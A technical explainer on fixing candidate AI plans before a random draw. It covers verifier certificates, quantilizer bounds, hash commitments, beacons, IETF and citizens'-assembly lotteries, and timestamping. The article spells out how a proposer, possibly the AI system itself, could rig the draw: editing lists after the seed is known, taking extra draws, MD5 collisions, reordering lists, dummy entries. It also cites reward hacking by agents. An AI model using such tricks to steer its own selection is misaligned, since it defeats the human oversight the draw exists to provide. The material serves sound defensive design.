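# Fixing the candidate plans before the random draw in AI plan selection

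## Why the plans must be fixed before the random number is known

Random plan selection is a way of deciding which of several plans an AI system should carry out. The proposer, which is either the system or the people who operate it, submits several plans. A program called the verifier checks each plan against a formal statement of what counts as safe. The plans that pass form the candidate set, and a random number picks one of them. The draw is meant to limit the proposer's influence. A proposer can get a plan it favours into the candidate set, but should not be able to affect whether that plan is picked.

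The list of plans must be fixed before the random number is known. If the proposer can still change the list afterwards, it can put its favourite plan in the position the number selects. Lottery organisers and election auditors have long dealt with the same problem, and most of the practical experience comes from them rather than from AI.

### What a passed check guarantees

The checking stage follows a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build it from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including uncertainty, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model. This certificate may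 be a complete proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. In automated medical research, for instance, the specification could cap how harmful a proposed molecule may be. The world model would then have to predict harmfulness from the molecule's structure. The verifier would reject any molecule for which it could not establish that the cap is met, and nobody would have to understand the inner workings of the AI system that proposed the molecule.

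A small working version exists for robots. In *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plan as a sequence of actions, and a standard validator steps through the plan in a symbolic model where every action has preconditions. The validator classifies the plan as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid, and for a failed plan it also returns the first step that went wrong. Xu and colleagues state that a "valid" result does not rule out mistakes in turning the real task into symbols, things missing from the symbolic model, or failures of perception and physical execution.

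A plan can pass the check and still do harm. Suppose a robot has to clear a table, and its specification limits collisions and grip force but has no rule about liquids. A plan that tips hot coffee over a guest would satisfy every rule. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robotic manipulation, lists gaps of this kind: incomplete predicates (the yes-or-no facts used to build the rules), stale perception, missing assumptions about contact, and geometrically impossible movements. The world model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues work out a simple case in which the model errs with probability at most ε at each step. A plan with a valid proof over n steps then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is about 90%.

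Writing the specification is hard. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safety in the plans of language-model agents, and they call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. The evidence is thin, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty grade and expect further studies to change the figures substantially. A case study in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) suggests the same difficulty for GPT-5, now an older model. GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether they had the right meaning remained an open question.

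The check is still useful. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes RoboGuard, a system that translates safety rules into temporal logic (a formal language for what must always or never happen) and reconciles a possibly malicious plan with those rules. Under worst-case attacks, it cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3%. But as checking improves, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. Ammann makes this point about large-scale proof search in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA. He argues that trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit these with particular care.

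### Why draw at random instead of taking the best plan

After the verifier rejects the plans that fail, somebody still has to choose among those that pass. The obvious choice, the plan with the highest usefulness score, is risky because a hard search for high scores is also a search for mistakes in the scoring and holes in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proxy for harm can agree well with human judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises against the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Dantas and colleagues report a similar effect in a study of agents that carry out transactions. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study that nobody has replicated yet.

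A random choice among good plans weakens this pressure. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) calculated the size of this effect for an agent that can settle in any of many states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward, and the two differ in a few corrupt states. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game collected a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may end up in a corrupt state and stay there. It could instead set a threshold, list every state whose observed reward reaches it, and pick one at random.

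Suppose that at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and that good states are plentiful, meaning that for any threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states reach it. The best threshold is then about 0.968. At least 3.2% of states reach it, so a random pick among them is corrupt with a probability of at most about 3.2%. The agent can therefore expect a true reward of at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises can lose nearly all of the reward. Randomising helps because the errors tend to be in the states that a maximiser seeks out. If corrupt states were scattered at random, it would achieve nothing, as Everitt and colleagues point out.

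The general form of the idea is a little older. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced research fellow Jessica Taylor's work on what she called the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution γ, which assigns a probability γ(a) to each possible action a. The base might reflect how likely a human would be to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to γ. It imitates the base when q = 1 and approaches a maximiser as q shrinks towards zero.

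Its safety bound takes a few lines to derive. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base, so rescaling them to a total of 1 divides each probability by q. An action on the boundary may get less, and every other action gets zero. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Then, for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost of action a that the utility function leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

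expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

A draw from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of a draw from the base, and a draw from the top 1% at most 100 times. The bound is useful because nobody has to know what c is. It holds for every hidden cost at once, including those the specification's writers never thought of.

No other way of choosing gives a better guarantee of this kind. If a method takes some action a with probability above γ(a)/q, and all of the hidden cost falls on that action, the method's expected cost is more than 1/q times that of the base. *When to use quantilization* applies this result to a popular compromise, maximising utility minus a penalty for unusual actions. An agent that does this still tends to settle on one fixed action, so its possible loss has no limit.

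The bound also requires that hidden effects are never beneficial. *When to use quantilization* shows that if they can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, only plain imitation of the base keeps a guarantee, because a quantilizer may keep the base's large losses and drop the gains that offset them. MIRI also mentions that quantilizers can behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 1/8, one decision can do up to 8 times as much harm as the base, and two separate decisions can do up to 64 times as much if the harm comes only from a particular combination of the two.

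How much of this carries over to a candidate set depends on where the plans come from. Suppose they are independent samples from a base distribution that people have reason to trust, and a fraction q of such samples passes the verifier. A uniform draw among the passing samples then selects each passing plan a with probability γ(a)/q, so the same bound holds. If one sample in twenty passes, the expected cost is at most 20 times that of the base distribution. If a proposer instead writes the plans to suit itself, there is no trusted base distribution and the 1/q bound no longer applies. A uniform draw still gives some protection: if one of eight passing plans is harmful, the draw selects it with probability 1/8, whereas choosing by score might select it every time. That protection weakens if the list is full of near-copies of the harmful plan, because a uniform draw favours the most numerous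 kind of outcome. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a random first move in a video game.

Both guarantees, the 1/q bound and the plain 1/8, assume that the stated probabilities are the real ones. Whether they are depends on who knew what and when. Cryptography provides the tools for settling that.

### Hashes, commitments, seeds and beacons

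A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is one sentence or a thousand pages of plans. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same hash, or recover an unknown input from its hash unless the input is easy to guess.

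These properties make a hash useful as a commitment, a short published value that fixes data so that nobody can later change it unnoticed. The operator of the draw lists the eight plans in order in a file, computes the file's hash, and publishes only the hash. The operator later opens the commitment by publishing the file, which any outsider can hash and compare with the published value. A commitment is binding if its maker cannot open it to anything other than the original data, and hiding if the published value reveals nothing about the data before the opening.

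A hash of the file alone is binding but may hide very little. If outsiders know the eight plans but not their order, an ordinary computer can hash all 40,320 possible orders almost at once and find the one that matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the file before hashing it and disclose that value when the commitment is opened. Binding matters most for a fair draw, but hiding also matters when the plans are confidential or when seeing the list early would help someone interfere.

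The selection rule is a fixed procedure that uses a random value, the seed, to choose a plan. An operator can name a seed before it exists by using a beacon, a public service that publishes random values on a schedule in numbered rounds. For example, the published record can say that the draw will use the round due at noon tomorrow. This requires that nobody can predict or influence the value and that anyone can check it afterwards. The record may not change after the freeze deadline, which must come before the round.

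### Eight plans and a known seed

Suppose eight plans have passed the verifier and are numbered 1 to 8. The seed is a five-digit number from 00000 to 99999, and the selected plan's number is the remainder after dividing the seed by 8, plus one. Each plan is selected by exactly 12,500 of the 100,000 possible seeds, so a random seed gives all eight the same chance.

The seed turns out to be 29319. Dividing it by 8 leaves a remainder of 7. Adding one gives 8, so the system carries out the eighth plan.

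If the proposer fixes the list before anyone can know the seed, each of the eight plans has a one in eight chance of being selected. A proposer who learns the seed first can do the division in a few seconds, see that it selects position 8, and put the favoured plan there. That plan is then certain to win, even if the seed came from a perfect source of randomness and the selection rule is fair.

Checking the arithmetic afterwards does not expose the trick. An outsider who receives the list, the rule and the seed will divide 29319 by 8, get a remainder of 7 and arrive at position 8. An honest draw would leave the same list and the same arithmetic, so the outsider needs evidence of when the list became final to tell the two apart.

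A more complex selection rule does not fix this. The operator could hash the list and the seed together and take the remainder of that hash, so that the winning position is not obvious from the seed. But a proposer who knows the seed can still try a list, compute the result, change a comma in one of the plans and compute again. Each version of the list behaves like a fresh draw in which the favoured plan has one chance in eight. The proposer needs eight attempts on average, and 35 versions are enough for a 99% chance of success.

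### The price of extra chances

The comma trick is one case of a wider problem. Even a proposer that knows nothing about the seed in advance can gain control by getting several draws and keeping the one it prefers. It might withdraw a list after an unfavorable result and submit another, or reserve several beacon rounds and decide later which one counts.

Let p be the probability that one draw gives the favoured plan. The draw misses with probability 1 − p. If there are k independent draws, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k. A proposer who is free to choose among the results needs only one hit, so its chance of success is

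1 − (1 − p)^k.

For eight plans and a uniform draw, p is 1/8:

| Draws to choose from | Chance of getting the favoured plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 23.4% |
| 5 | 48.7% |
| 10 | 73.7% |
| 20 | 93.1% |

If an operator prefers one of eight plans, drawing ten times instead of once raises the chance of selecting it from one in eight to almost three in four, even if every draw is fair. Avoiding a plan is easier, because an operator who can redraw once gets a disliked plan only if both draws select it, which happens one time in 64.

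Extra chances also loosen the quantilizer's bound. An action must turn up in at least one of the k draws to be chosen, so its probability is at most k times Q(a). The cap on expected cost therefore rises from 1/q to k/q times the cost under the base distribution. Choosing among ten draws from the top 10% gives a cap of 100 times, the same as a single draw from the top 1%. Knowing the seed before the list is final is worse, because then there is no fixed cap. The proposer can give probability 1 to an action that the base distribution would produce once in a million draws, and any hidden cost of that action then counts a million times as heavily as it does under the base.

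## What has to be fixed: the list, its order and the selection rule

Anything that affects the result and is still open when the seed appears gives the proposer extra chances to influence which plan wins. The order of the list, the weights and the arithmetic all affect the result, so they go into the commitment record with the plans before the freeze deadline. The record is complete if two strangers who have it and the seed, and who never speak to each other, would arrive at the same plan.

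The best-documented model is the yearly draw at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The IETF picks ten members of its nominating committee by lot from a pool of volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), usually known as RFC 3797, sets out the method, which the IETF still uses. Because the IETF draws people, who need no safety certificate, the fields below for certificates and software versions adapt the method to AI plans.

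### The record, field by field

The plans need a fixed byte format because two files that look identical on a screen can differ in their bytes, and so in their hashes. Thomson (2023), in *A Verifiable Random Selection Process*, an alternative proposal for the IETF draw, warns that two names can look the same but consist of different characters. A plan stored as structured data can vary harmlessly in many similar ways, such as in the order of its fields or a space at the end of a line. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of the same list. If the seed depends on the bytes of the list, each version leads to its own result, and the operator can decide after the draw which version was meant.

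The remedy is a canonical format, a set of rules that allows only one way to write each plan. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses one in a protocol that draws random samples from private data, such as secret test questions for AI models. The specification has a version number and includes test cases, so that independently written programs produce exactly the same bytes.

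The order of the list matters whenever the rule picks a position. In the earlier example, the seed 29319 selected position 8 of 8. If the record contains the plans but not their order, the operator can sort them afterwards by name, length, date or score, in ascending or descending order. Each criterion has a one in four chance of putting the favoured plan at one end of the list, and the operator can then choose the direction that puts it in position 8. With four unrelated criteria, the operator can get the favoured plan selected 68% of the time, using an order that looks natural. RIPE, a forum of European network operators, avoids this problem by numbering the volunteers for its own committee in the order their forms arrive.

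Weights determine how likely each plan is to win. A quantilizer needs them because it draws actions in proportion to a base distribution. Someone who can still adjust the weights after the draw can shift the plans' ranges so that a neighbouring plan wins.

The record should also contain each plan's safety certificate and the exact versions of the world model, specification and verifier used to produce it. If these versions aren't fixed, the operator can repeat the check after the draw, using a stricter specification to remove a drawn plan they dislike or a laxer one to keep a favoured plan that should have failed. The record should include the verifier's settings too. A proof search with a ten-minute limit may succeed on a fast computer and fail on a slow one. Storing the finished proof avoids this problem, since anyone can check it without repeating the search.

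The freeze deadline needs a time zone. One volunteer for the RIPE committee submitted the form so close to the deadline that the chair had to decide afterwards which time zone applied, and chose UTC. Nobody knew the seed at that point, but deciding after the draw would have let the chair choose between two lists with different winners.

The record has to specify the seed source down to the exact round. Karamuk and colleagues use drand quicknet, a beacon run jointly by several parties that publishes one value per round, every three seconds. If a record promises only "a quicknet value from tomorrow afternoon", there are 7,200 values to choose from between noon and six o'clock, and an operator who favours one of eight plans waits 24 seconds on average for a value that selects it. Sources outside cryptography can be ambiguous in other ways. Eastlake reports trouble with stock market figures,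 because trading stops, companies merge, and a volume once published in thousands may later appear in hundreds. The record therefore also has to specify what happens if the source is late, early or cancelled. If an unforeseen ambiguity still arises, Eastlake sees little choice except to make a reasonable decision and rely on the administrator's good faith.

Exception rules deal with a drawn plan that turns out to be unusable, for example because a machine it needs has broken down. Without such rules, the operator can declare an unwelcome plan unusable and pick the replacement. Taking the next plan in a random order fixed by the same seed is better, but an operator who can make a plan fail would know which plan comes next. Eastlake's 2023 draft of a revised RFC 3797 addresses the same problem in the selection of IETF volunteers. The whole order is public by the time a volunteer declines to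 serve, so that person would be handing the seat to a known successor. The draft allows the next name on the list only when the administrator enforces a simple rule, such as an eligibility requirement, and calls for fresh randomness after a refusal. Fresh randomness would also be the remedy where an operator can make a plan fail.

### Tying the seed to the record

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon and describes a general way to use one. The procedure in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* has three steps:

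1. Publish a statement S that describes exactly how the draw will work and which future beacon value it will use.
2. When that value, R, appears, join S and R end to end and hash the result: Z = Hash(S‖R). Z is the seed.
3. Carry out the procedure described in S, with Z as the source of all the random numbers it needs.

For plan selection, S is the commitment record or a hash of it, so each record gets its own final seed. Two organisations that use the same beacon value for different draws therefore get unrelated seeds. Changing even a comma in the record after the draw changes Z, so the published result does not follow from the edited version.

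Binding also weakens one way of cheating before the draw. Suppose the seed is simply R and the rule takes the remainder after division by 8. A proposer could secretly register eight records of the same eight plans, rotating the list so that the favourite is in a different position each time. One of the eight records would then select the favourite, whatever the value of R. With Hash(S‖R), each record gets its own seed, and the proposer cannot arrange the lists to cover every outcome. The eight records then act as eight separate draws, and the chance that at least one selects the favourite is about 66%. This is still far too high, and only a limit on the number of records can reduce it.

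S has to be final before R exists, because someone who already knows R can try one version of S after another, as in the comma trick. Binding does not prevent this, and the formula cannot show that S was final in time. Karamuk and colleagues point out that S can also be varied by reordering the list, changing the random salts or adding a dummy item. In their tests, a laptop took 200 milliseconds to prepare a commitment to 100,000 items. At that speed, the eight attempts needed on average would take less than two seconds.

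NIST also describes a refinement for people who distrust the beacon. The operator puts a commitment to a secret number into S and mixes that number into the seed after R appears. Whoever runs the beacon then cannot predict the result either. But the operator learns the result before anyone else and may decide not to reveal the secret.

### Publishing the plans or only their hashes

Publishing the full list is the easiest form of commitment to check, because anyone can read the plans, count them, look for near-copies and rerun the verifier before the draw. Publication is unsuitable if the plans contain trade secrets or personal data, or if early knowledge of the list would help someone sabotage a plan.

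In that case the operator can publish a list of salted hashes. A salt is random data added to a plan before hashing, so that outsiders can't identify the plan by hashing their guesses. Karamuk and colleagues give every item its own 32-byte salt, and the data holder opens an item by revealing its data, salt and hash. If all eight plans shared one salt, opening the drawn plan would reveal that salt, and outsiders could then test their guesses about the other seven.

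A Merkle tree reduces the list to a single hash. For eight plans, the operator computes eight salted hashes, hashes them in pairs to get four, pairs those to get two, and hashes the two together to get the root. The published record contains only the root and the number of plans. To prove that a plan is number 5, the operator discloses the plan and its salt, the hash of plan 6, the combined hash of plans 7 and 8, and the combined hash of plans 1 to 4. A checker can use these to recompute the root. This also proves the plan's position, since a different position would combine the hashes in a different order.

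| | Full list | Salted hashes | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees before the draw | Every plan | One hash per plan | One hash and the number of plans |
| Size for 100,000 plans | All the plans | About 6.7 MB | 32 bytes plus the number |
| Hashes from the tree needed to check one plan | None | None | 17 (544 bytes) |
| Can outsiders judge all the plans before the draw? | Yes | No | No |

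The figure for salted hashes uses the 67 bytes per item that Karamuk and colleagues measured. They consider the size of the commitment the main obstacle to larger data sets and list a Merkle version as future work. The space that a Merkle version would save doesn't matter for a draw among eight plans.

If the list is hidden, a proposer can commit to one real plan and seven entries of meaningless data, which a full list would expose. If the exception rules then skip unusable entries and move to the next, the real plan wins whatever the seed is. Karamuk and colleagues count a selected item that the data holder cannot open as a failure of the audit, which removes the benefit of meaningless entries in their setting. A plan draw could similarly be declared a failure when the selected entry has no valid plan behind it. It could also require the operator to open all eight entries afterwards, though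 this would disclose the losing plans.

Whether a published hash fixes the list depends on the hash function. In November 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a hash as a commitment to their prediction of the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They used MD5, an older function with a 128-bit output. They had prepared twelve PDF files, each predicting a different winner and all with the published hash. Each file contained bytes that did not show on the page and were computed to make the hashes match. If any of the twelve won, the three could have revealed the matching file and appeared to have known the result a year ahead.

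A proposer could do the same with lists of plans by preparing eight files that share one MD5 hash, each with the favoured plan in a different position. Once the seed was published, the proposer would reveal the file that had the favoured plan in the selected position. Even NIST's formula gives no protection if S contains only the MD5 hash of the list, because all eight files then produce the same seed. The record must name a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Karamuk and colleagues assume that SHA-256 has this property.

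### Turning the seed into a choice

RFC 3797 also uses MD5, but for mixing lottery numbers into a random value. The 2007 attack works only if the attacker writes both inputs, and nobody who wants to influence the committee can choose the lottery numbers.

The procedure begins by turning the lottery results into an unambiguous string. The numbers from each source go in ascending order, because some newspapers print them as drawn and others sorted. Each number ends with a full stop and each source with a slash. Eastlake's worked example has a pool of 25 volunteers and three invented sources. The first produces 9319, the second 2, 5, 12, 8 and 10, and the third 9, 18, 26, 34, 41 and 45. The resulting string is

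9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./

For the first selection, the administrator adds a two-byte counter with the value 0 at both ends of the string and computes the MD5 hash. Read as a whole number, the hash is divided by 25, and the remainder plus one is the position of the selected volunteer. For the second selection the counter is 1 and the divisor 24, because one name has left the list, and so on. The first four selections look like this:

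| Hash begins with | Divisor | Remainder | Position among those left | Selected (original number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990DD0A5 | 25 | 16 | 17 | Lee (17) |
| 3691E55C | 24 | 6 | 7 | Doc (7) |
| FE814EDF | 23 | 1 | 2 | Mary (2) |
| 1863CCAC | 22 | 13 | 14 | Charity (16) |

Charity moves from number 16 to position 14 because Mary and Doc, who stood further up, have already left the list.

Small ambiguities in such a description can change the winner. Eastlake's draft replaces MD5 with SHA-256, which outputs 256 bits, but later in the same step still refers to 128-bit MD5 values. A programmer who follows the later wording and cuts the hash to 128 bits will usually select different people from one who keeps all 256. The draft settles such ambiguities by referring to its example code. A commitment record for AI plans could likewise include the program and a few test cases with known results.

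**How much randomness the draw needs.** Choosing one of eight plans takes three random bits, since three coin tosses have eight possible outcomes. In general, selecting N items from a pool of P takes as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible selections, P! / (N! (P − N)!). The draft gives these approximate values:

| Pool size | Bits to select 1 | Bits to select 10 |
|---|---|---|
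| 60 | 5.9 | 36 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 150 | 7.2 | 50 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 54 |
| 250 | 8.0 | 58 |

If the random number has too few bits, some selections can never occur. For example, there are about 3.3 million ways to choose ten people from 25, but a four-digit lottery number can produce at most 10,000 of them. Hashing the number does not help, because 10,000 inputs give at most 10,000 outputs.

A seed with few possible values has a second weakness, which also affects a draw of a single plan. Thomson notes that an attacker could compute every possible outcome in advance and choose the entries to suit. *Candidate Selection* (Hoffman, 2023), for example, uses the closing value of the FTSE 100 share index as the random value. Only its last three digits are hard to predict, which leaves about 1,000 possibilities. If the rule uses Hash(S‖R), the favoured plan wins for about 125 of those values under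 a typical version of an eight-plan list. A proposer who tries a million versions will find one where it wins for about 178, which raises the plan's chance from 12.5% to almost 18% before anyone knows the index.

A proposer can look for a list that does well across all possible closing values, without predicting which one will occur. Hoffman therefore underestimates the problem in putting the possible gain for a candidate with a free choice of name at no more than 0.1%, on the grounds that the candidate would have to predict the exact closing value. A 256-bit beacon value prevents this kind of search, because nobody can check all the possible values and the differences between versions of the list are negligible over so many.

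If the rule divides a random number by the number of plans and uses the remainder to pick one, it favours plans near the start of the list unless the number of possible random values is a multiple of the number of plans. Suppose 100 plans have passed and the rule uses one random byte, which has 256 possible values. The values 0 to 199 produce each remainder twice, and the other 56 values produce the remainders 0 to 55 once more. Each of the first 56 plans has a 3 in 256 chance of being picked, while each of the other 44 has a 2 in 256 chance. A proposer that controls the order could put its favourite plan near the top, making it 50% more likely to win than a plan at the bottom.

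This effect, known as modulo bias, nearly disappears when the random number is much larger than the list. An MD5 value has 2^128 possibilities, so in a pool of 100 people, no two people's chances can differ by more than 1 in 2^128. Eastlake considers such deviations insignificant. Rejection sampling removes the bias completely. In the example with 100 plans, the program discards any byte from 200 to 255 and takes the next one, which leaves exactly two values for each plan. Each draw uses 1.28 bytes on average. Because a draw may need more than one random number, the record must also specify where further numbers come from. Karamuk and colleagues produce them by hashing a counter with the seed as the key.

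An operator who wants a ranked list of substitutes as well as a winner can draw several plans with the Fisher-Yates shuffle, a standard method. The program swaps the first item with one picked at random from the whole list, then swaps the second with one picked at random from the second position onwards, and so on. After m steps, the first m places contain a random selection in random order. The program can stop there, which makes it a partial shuffle. Karamuk and colleagues use this method to draw samples of a fixed size.

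A Fisher-Yates shuffle is as fair as the RFC 3797 method, but the same random numbers can select different plans. For example, if the list runs from A to H and the random numbers select the third item and then the first of those remaining, both methods select C first. RFC 3797 removes C and closes the gap, so its second selection is A. Fisher-Yates swaps C with A, which leaves B first among the remaining items, so its second selection is B. If the record specifies only that the program will "shuffle the list", the operator can choose between A and B by picking the method after the random numbers are known.

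**Weighted draws.** If some plans should be more likely than others, the program adds up their weights in list order. For example, if four plans have weights of 50, 25, 15 and 10, the running totals are 50, 75, 90 and 100. The program draws a random number from 1 to 100 and selects the first plan whose running total is at least that large, so 83 selects the third plan. If the weights were not fixed before the draw, the operator could see the 83 and change the last two weights to 5 and 20. The totals would then be 50, 75, 80 and 100, and 83 would select the fourth plan. Whole-number weights are better than decimals, which different computers may round differently.

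NIST describes the same method for choosing public officials for a financial audit, with probabilities that depend on private details such as salary and years in the job. The auditor publishes commitments to these details, along with zero-knowledge proofs. These show, without revealing the underlying data, that each weight follows from the formula, that the weights add up to 1, and that the drawn name fits the random value. An operator with confidential plans could use this method to keep the weights secret as well. Hoffman's simpler method for small whole-number weights is to enter a candidate several times under numbered names. In his example, a party with 27 of 54 seats gets 27 entries and so half the chances.

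Thomson's and Hoffman's programs hash each candidate's label together with the random value and sort the results, instead of selecting by position in the list. Hoffman takes the highest hashes and Thomson the lowest. The order of the original list therefore doesn't matter, and a late removal doesn't change the ranking of the other candidates. Under a remainder rule, a late removal can change which plan wins. With the seed 29319 and eight plans, the remainder is 7 and position 8 wins. If one plan drops out, the remainder after division by 7 is 3 and position 4 wins.

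This tolerance is useful for honest corrections, but it also helps a dishonest proposer. Someone who knows the seed can invent labels until one ranks first, without changing the order of the other entries. Combining the sorting rule with a seed of the form Hash(S‖R), where S includes the full list, removes the tolerance because any change to the list reshuffles every entry. This is probably the safer choice for AI plans, since a proposer can always submit its plan for the next decision, whereas a volunteer may have a good reason for joining the list late.

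### The IETF draw of July 2026

The most recent IETF draw shows how such a record works in practice. On 8 July 2026, in *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026), the chair of the nominating committee announced that the final list of volunteers had been published and named four lotteries as seed sources:

| Lottery | Numbers used | Date of draw |
|---|---|---|
| US Powerball | 6 | 8 July |
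| EuroMillions | 7 | 10 July |
| Lotterywest (Australia) | 6 | 10 July |
| NZ Lotto | 7, including the bonus number | 11 July |

These sources are labelled "updated" in the subject line, but the message does not identify any change. The committee's timetable had scheduled their publication for 23 June. The message closely follows the wording of *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025). There, "updated" meant that the previous chair, after complaints about the timing, had moved all the lotteries to dates after the period for contesting the list. The 2026 chair may simply have reused the subject line.

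One of the four lotteries took place on the day of the announcement, which left little time for objections before the first numbers came out. The other three were still two or three days away, and they were enough to keep the result unpredictable. Thomson estimates that a public lottery often provides more than 20 bits of randomness, so three would provide over 60. Selecting ten people from the 168 on the list takes about 52.

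The chair published the result in *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) with the lottery numbers, the combined string and all the hashes, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Filling the ten seats took thirteen selections because the IETF allows at most two members with the same affiliation. The third and fifth people selected worked for Huawei, so the chair passed over three more Huawei employees, who came seventh, ninth and eleventh.

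The rule was known beforehand, and the seed determined the order of the replacements. Applying the rule still took some judgement, because the five had entered their employer in five different ways, including "Huawei" and "Huawei International Pte. Ltd". Nobody would seriously dispute this case, but for AI plans a rule such as "no two plans from the same supplier" could decide the outcome. It would be better to assign each plan to a supplier in the record itself.

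### Citizens' assemblies chosen from a list of panels

The IETF draws individuals one after another. Some citizens' assemblies are a closer parallel to AI plan selection because their draw can pick a complete option that has already passed a check. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected by lot, who deliberate on a public question. The organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age and gender, and a panel must satisfy all of them. Existing algorithms give every volunteer as equal a chance of selection as the quotas permit, but the public cannot easily follow how they work.

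*Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) proposes separating the difficult computation from the draw. Software first prepares m panels that each meet the quotas, and a uniform lottery then picks one. The draw is simple enough to carry out in front of an audience, for instance with numbered balls. Flanigan and colleagues tested the approach on data from real assemblies and found that it could be both fair and transparent.

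The method loses a little precision. A volunteer's chance of serving is the number of panels that include them, divided by m. With 1,000 panels, someone who appears on 83 of them has an 8.3% chance, and chances can only change in steps of 0.1 percentage points. If the perfectly fair value were 8.34%, the list could not reproduce it exactly. But volunteers who have the published list can count their own appearances and work out their chances before the draw.

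A panel corresponds to a plan, the quotas to the safety specification and the software to the proposer. The main difference is how the list is made. Flanigan and colleagues want panels that spread the chances as evenly as possible among the volunteers, while a proposer may fill its list with plans that all serve the same interest. If 600 of 1,000 safe plans buy equipment from the proposer's own subsidiary, the subsidiary has a 60% chance of a sale, however well the draw is run. Outsiders can count those plans before the draw if the full list is public, just as volunteers can count their panels, but not if the proposer publishes only salted hashes or a Merkle root.

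## Proving that the commitment came first

A hash shows what an operator committed to, but not when. Suppose the seed comes out at noon. At 12:05 the operator uses the comma trick to find a winning list, hashes it and dates the file 11:00. The hash matches the list, but the date proves nothing, because anyone can type a false date or change a computer's clock. To prove that the commitment came before the seed, the operator needs evidence from a source it doesn't control.

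### No older than, no younger than

Cryptographers worked out the basic method in the early 1990s. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains how to show that a digital document was created after one time and before another.

The maker of a document can prove that it is no older than a certain moment by including something nobody could have predicted before then. For example, an operator might copy the beacon value published at 11:00 into the commitment record. Nobody knew the value earlier, so the record cannot have been complete before 11:00. The value dates only the record as a whole, since an operator can put a plan written last year into a record made today.

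To prove that a document existed by a certain time, its maker can use it to cause an event that other people observe. For example, the operator might send the record's hash to an outside party, who notes that it arrived at 11:30. Nobody can compose a record afterwards to fit an existing hash, so the record must have existed by then. If other evidence shows that the record was not finished before 11:00, a checker knows that the operator finished it between 11:00 and 11:30.

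The registration at 11:30 protects the draw. A record can safely be made a week before the seed, but may be worthless if made even a second after it. Even an honest correction is too late by then. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* explains that someone who has found an error could wait for the result before deciding whether to report it.

Proof that something was not created before a certain time matters more for the beacon itself. If the beacon's operator computed next week's values today and gave them to a proposer, the proposer could register a rigged list well before the deadline. NIST allows its beacon to include publicly verifiable outside values, which prove that the beacon could not have computed certain outputs before a given time.

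### Who confirms the time

The simplest outside party is a timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (RFC 3161; Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines how one works. The operator sends the authority a hash of the record, but not the record itself, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. A token may also include the accuracy of its time. If the time is 11:59:58 and the accuracy is five seconds, the authority may have issued the token as late as 12:00:03, so the token does not prove that the record came before a noon draw.

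The checker has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its protection of the signing key. A corrupt authority can put any time it likes into a token, and so can a thief who has the key. To deal with a stolen key, Adams and colleagues suggest either keeping a log of all issued tokens, which may help to tell genuine tokens from backdated ones, or using tokens from two different authorities.

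Neither remedy stops an operator from showing different records to different people. The standard forbids the authority from naming the requester in the token, so an operator can obtain tokens for eight lists in the morning and present only the winning list, with its genuine token, in the afternoon.

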